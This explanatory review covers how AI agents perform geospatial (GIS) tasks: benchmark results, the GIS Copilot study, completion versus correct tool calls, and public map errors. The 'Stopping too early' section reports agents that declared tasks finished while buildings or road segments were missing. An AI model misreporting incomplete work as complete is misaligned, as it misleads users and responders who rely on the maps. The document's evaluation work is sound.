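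Although the agents had a full desktop available, in 11 of the 13 successful runs they got the result by writing a script in QGIS's Python console or a terminal. In the other two, they clicked on the aircraft one by one. This doesn't prove that scripts are the better method, because better models may write more scripts. Across all the scientific software in the benchmark, successful runs used more commands, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared runs by the same model in the same field.

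### Stopping too early

The building task is the clearest example of an agent reporting an incomplete job as finished. The scene has 12 buildings, four large ones and eight small sheds. Eight runs produced outlines, and none checked whether they covered every building. Seven runs left buildings out and reported that they had finished, and six of those had outlined mainly the large ones. A building count from the typical file would be about a third of the true number. GPT-6 Astra did best, outlining 10 of the 12.

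On the road task, Claude Fable 5.1 drew five correct segments in 10 steps and reported that it was done, but it scored 0.76 because part of the network was missing. GPT-6 Astra drew the whole network with one script in four steps and scored 0.98. Claude Opus 5 took 88 steps, repaired gaps along the way and scored 0.90.

An agent can miss a mistake if it checks a result only against the data used to produce it. To align a radar image with an optical one, Fable 5.1 matched four points between them, fitted a transformation and found an average error of 2.8 pixels at those same points. At 104 other points, the error was 216 pixels, which would misplace a building by more than 100 metres even if each pixel covered only half a metre. The small error at the fitted points showed that they agreed with one another, but the distortion varied across the image, so four points were too few to correct it.

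The seven runs that solved the vegetation task all read the contents of their results table before stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped after five steps with an empty table. Missing buildings are harder to catch by reading the table, because a table of four outlines looks complete. The agent would have to search the image again piece by piece. Fable 5.1 did something similar on the damage task, cropping before-and-after images of each building. It graded 20 of the 30 buildings correctly, while the other runs that gave grades got 8 to 13 right.

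Six tasks with one run each are too few to rank the top three models, but the results show that models from the second half of 2026 still make these mistakes.

### An assistant inside QGIS

In *GIS Copilot*, Akinboyewa, Li and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that works within QGIS but doesn't operate the graphical interface. The user loads layers and types a request. The assistant reads each layer's column names, CRS, extent and resolution, chooses from 390 documented tools, then writes and runs Python code. If the code fails, it reads the error and tries to fix it. The tests mainly used OpenAI's GPT models, including GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

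Akinboyewa and colleagues used 110 tasks at three levels and allowed up to three attempts at each. Basic tasks, such as drawing 2,000-foot zones around health facilities in Washington, D.C., need one tool. Intermediate tasks need several tools, and the user roughly describes the steps. In advanced tasks, the user gives only the goal.

| Level | Tasks | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
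|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 52 (87%) | 55 (92%) |
| Intermediate | 30 | 13 (43%) | 25 (83%) |
| Advanced | 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. Its text gives 95% for basic tasks and 80% for intermediate ones, which don't match those counts.

Overall, the assistant solved 86% of the tasks within three attempts but only 68% on the first. The first-attempt rate matters more to users who can't tell when a map is wrong, because they won't know to try again. An error message would prompt another attempt, but the counts don't include how many first attempts failed with one.

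The levels measure how much the user spells out, not how much spatial judgement the task needs. One advanced task is to map COVID-19 cases by US county, which takes an attribute join and a choropleth, like the GDP map at the start. The assistant found the matching county codes on its own and shaded counties by their number of cases, and the paper presents this as a success. As with GDP, though, cases per person would have made a more useful map than totals.

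Akinboyewa and colleagues found that the assistant generally picked the right tools. They attribute most failures to three problems but don't say how many of the 15 failed tasks each one caused.

The most common error was a wrong argument. In a search for camping sites within 1,000 metres of a road, the assistant chose a suitable distance tool but gave it the roads as lines. The tool accepts only rasters, so the code failed. The assistant needed to convert the lines to a raster first, a step the request didn't mention.

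Column names caused the second problem. Shapefiles, an old but common format for vector data, cut column names to 10 characters. When the assistant joined a population table to a shapefile, it looked for the full name and got an error. Akinboyewa and colleagues also warn about joining codes stored as text to codes stored as numbers. The code for Autauga County, Alabama, is 01001, but a spreadsheet that treats it as a number will store 1001. If the assistant turns that number back into text without restoring the zero, every county in Alabama, California and a few other states will fail to match.

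The third was coordinate systems, which the assistant often failed to convert between unless the user asked. In one task, it clipped an image to a boundary in a different CRS. *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which the same assistant merged four elevation rasters, reprojected them and calculated slope in one attempt, without help. But the prompt specified that the data was in degrees and, as in GISAgentBench, which CRS to use.

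### Finishing a task and getting it right

In disaster response, a wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place. Angelidis and colleagues reviewed twelve benchmarks in October 2026 to see how much of that work an agent could safely do. The review covers scores from GeoBenchX and GeoNatureAgent, as well as Geo-OLM, a 2025 study that ran several agent designs on the same 2,000 queries about satellite data. All the designs below used GPT-4o.

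| Agent design | Tasks completed (%) | Tool calls that were correct (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLLM-Engine | 82.6 | 74.1 | 8.5 |
| Geo-OLM | 95.1 | 86.0 | 9.1 |
| GeoLLM-QA | 62.3 | 52.5 | 9.8 |
| GeoLLM-Squad | 96.2 | 85.3 | 10.9 |
| Chameleon | 55.1 | 21.9 | 33.2 |
| Magentic | 79.7 | 25.4 | 54.3 |

Angelidis and colleagues conclude that completed work is often wrong. The table only partly supports this, because its first column is a share of tasks and its second is a share of tool calls. Magentic's 25.4% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of its finished tasks were wrong. A call counts as correct only if it has the right arguments and comes in the expected order, so, as in other comparisons of steps, an agent can lose points and still reach the right answer. The reference steps were also written by a language model.

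Agents with similar completion rates can differ widely in how often they make correct calls. Magentic and GeoLLM-Engine finished about the same share of tasks, but GeoLLM-Engine made correct calls almost three times as often. On 120 questions about an earthquake in Turkey, every design completed every task with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while the share of correct calls ranged from 58% to 96%.

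Earth-Bench shows the same pattern as DORA, where giving agents the correct order of tools hardly improved their answers. When Earth-Bench's questions spelled out the steps, all 13 models chose more of the right tools, but six of them scored the same or lower on their answers.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to count the collapsed buildings in a flooded area. It should outline the buildings in the image from before the flood, outline the collapsed ones in the image from after it, outline the water, overlay the water with the collapsed buildings, and count. If it uses the right tools in that order but overlays the water with the first set of outlines, it counts every building in the flooded area, and its answer is far too high.

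The data that agents fetch for themselves can also cause errors. In MapEval, all 11 models scored lower, by 16.5 points on average, when they had to get the facts from online map services than when the question supplied them. Spatial-Agent examined 68 failures and traced 79% to bad data from such services or search results that didn't match the request, and none to the way the agent had built its plan.

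Disasters make this harder because cloud or smoke often hides the ground and responders need radar, which passes through both. DORA's best agent solved 59% of the tasks that needed only optical images and 34% of those that also needed radar.

Angelidis and colleagues argue that agents should for now only look up images and draft maps that an analyst then corrects. They also propose measuring how often an agent gets the same task right several times in a row. If it succeeds in c out of n runs, they estimate the chance that k runs would all succeed as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs has an 80% success rate, but its estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row is 4/10, or 40%. Only one of the twelve benchmarks included repeated runs.

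### Mistakes that became public

GIS agents have moved beyond research. People have downloaded the QGIS assistant *Spatial Analysis Agent* 20,609 times, according to Akinboyewa and colleagues' plugin page. Esri, which makes the widely used ArcGIS software, is also opening its services to outside agents. Agents such as Claude can now search ArcGIS data and plan routes, according to *What's new in geospatial AI (November 2026)* (Legacion and Wynn, 2026). One example question is which five assets within a quarter of a mile to inspect next. Neither the download count nor the new connections show how often the agents answer correctly.

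In January 2026, a local office of the US National Weather Service posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map with invented towns, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod" (Mellen, *‘Whata Bod’*). The agency said the office had used AI to create the base map and had quickly corrected it (beSpacific, *‘Whata Bod’*). It deleted one post with the incorrect map on the Monday when the Washington Post asked about it.

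In July, a US government presentation at a global conference included a map of Africa with every country mislabelled. Reuters found a watermark showing that the map was made with OpenAI's tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*.

Both maps appear to have come from image generators, which draw labels as part of the picture. A GIS takes its labels from a table, so it is very unlikely to invent a town. An agent in a GIS is more likely to produce a map with the right names and borders but the wrong numbers. Anyone who knows Idaho can spot "Whata Bod", but a finished map doesn't show that the agent counted overlapping buffers twice. This may be part of why public reports of errors by GIS agents are harder to find. Organisations also have little incentive to publish mistakes they catch themselves.

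Case reports like these show which errors get past the people who publish a map, and sometimes the consequences, which here seem to have been embarrassment and a correction. They can't show how often errors happen, because nobody has reported how many AI-made maps the agencies produced.

To measure its agent's error rate, an organisation would have to keep every map the agent makes and have an analyst redo a random sample. If 3 maps out of 100 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 9%. Emergency services could measure it without risk by running an agent on past disasters and comparing its maps with those analysts delivered at the time, or by running it during a live event without releasing the results. Angelidis and colleagues found no published study of either kind for agents that work with satellite data.
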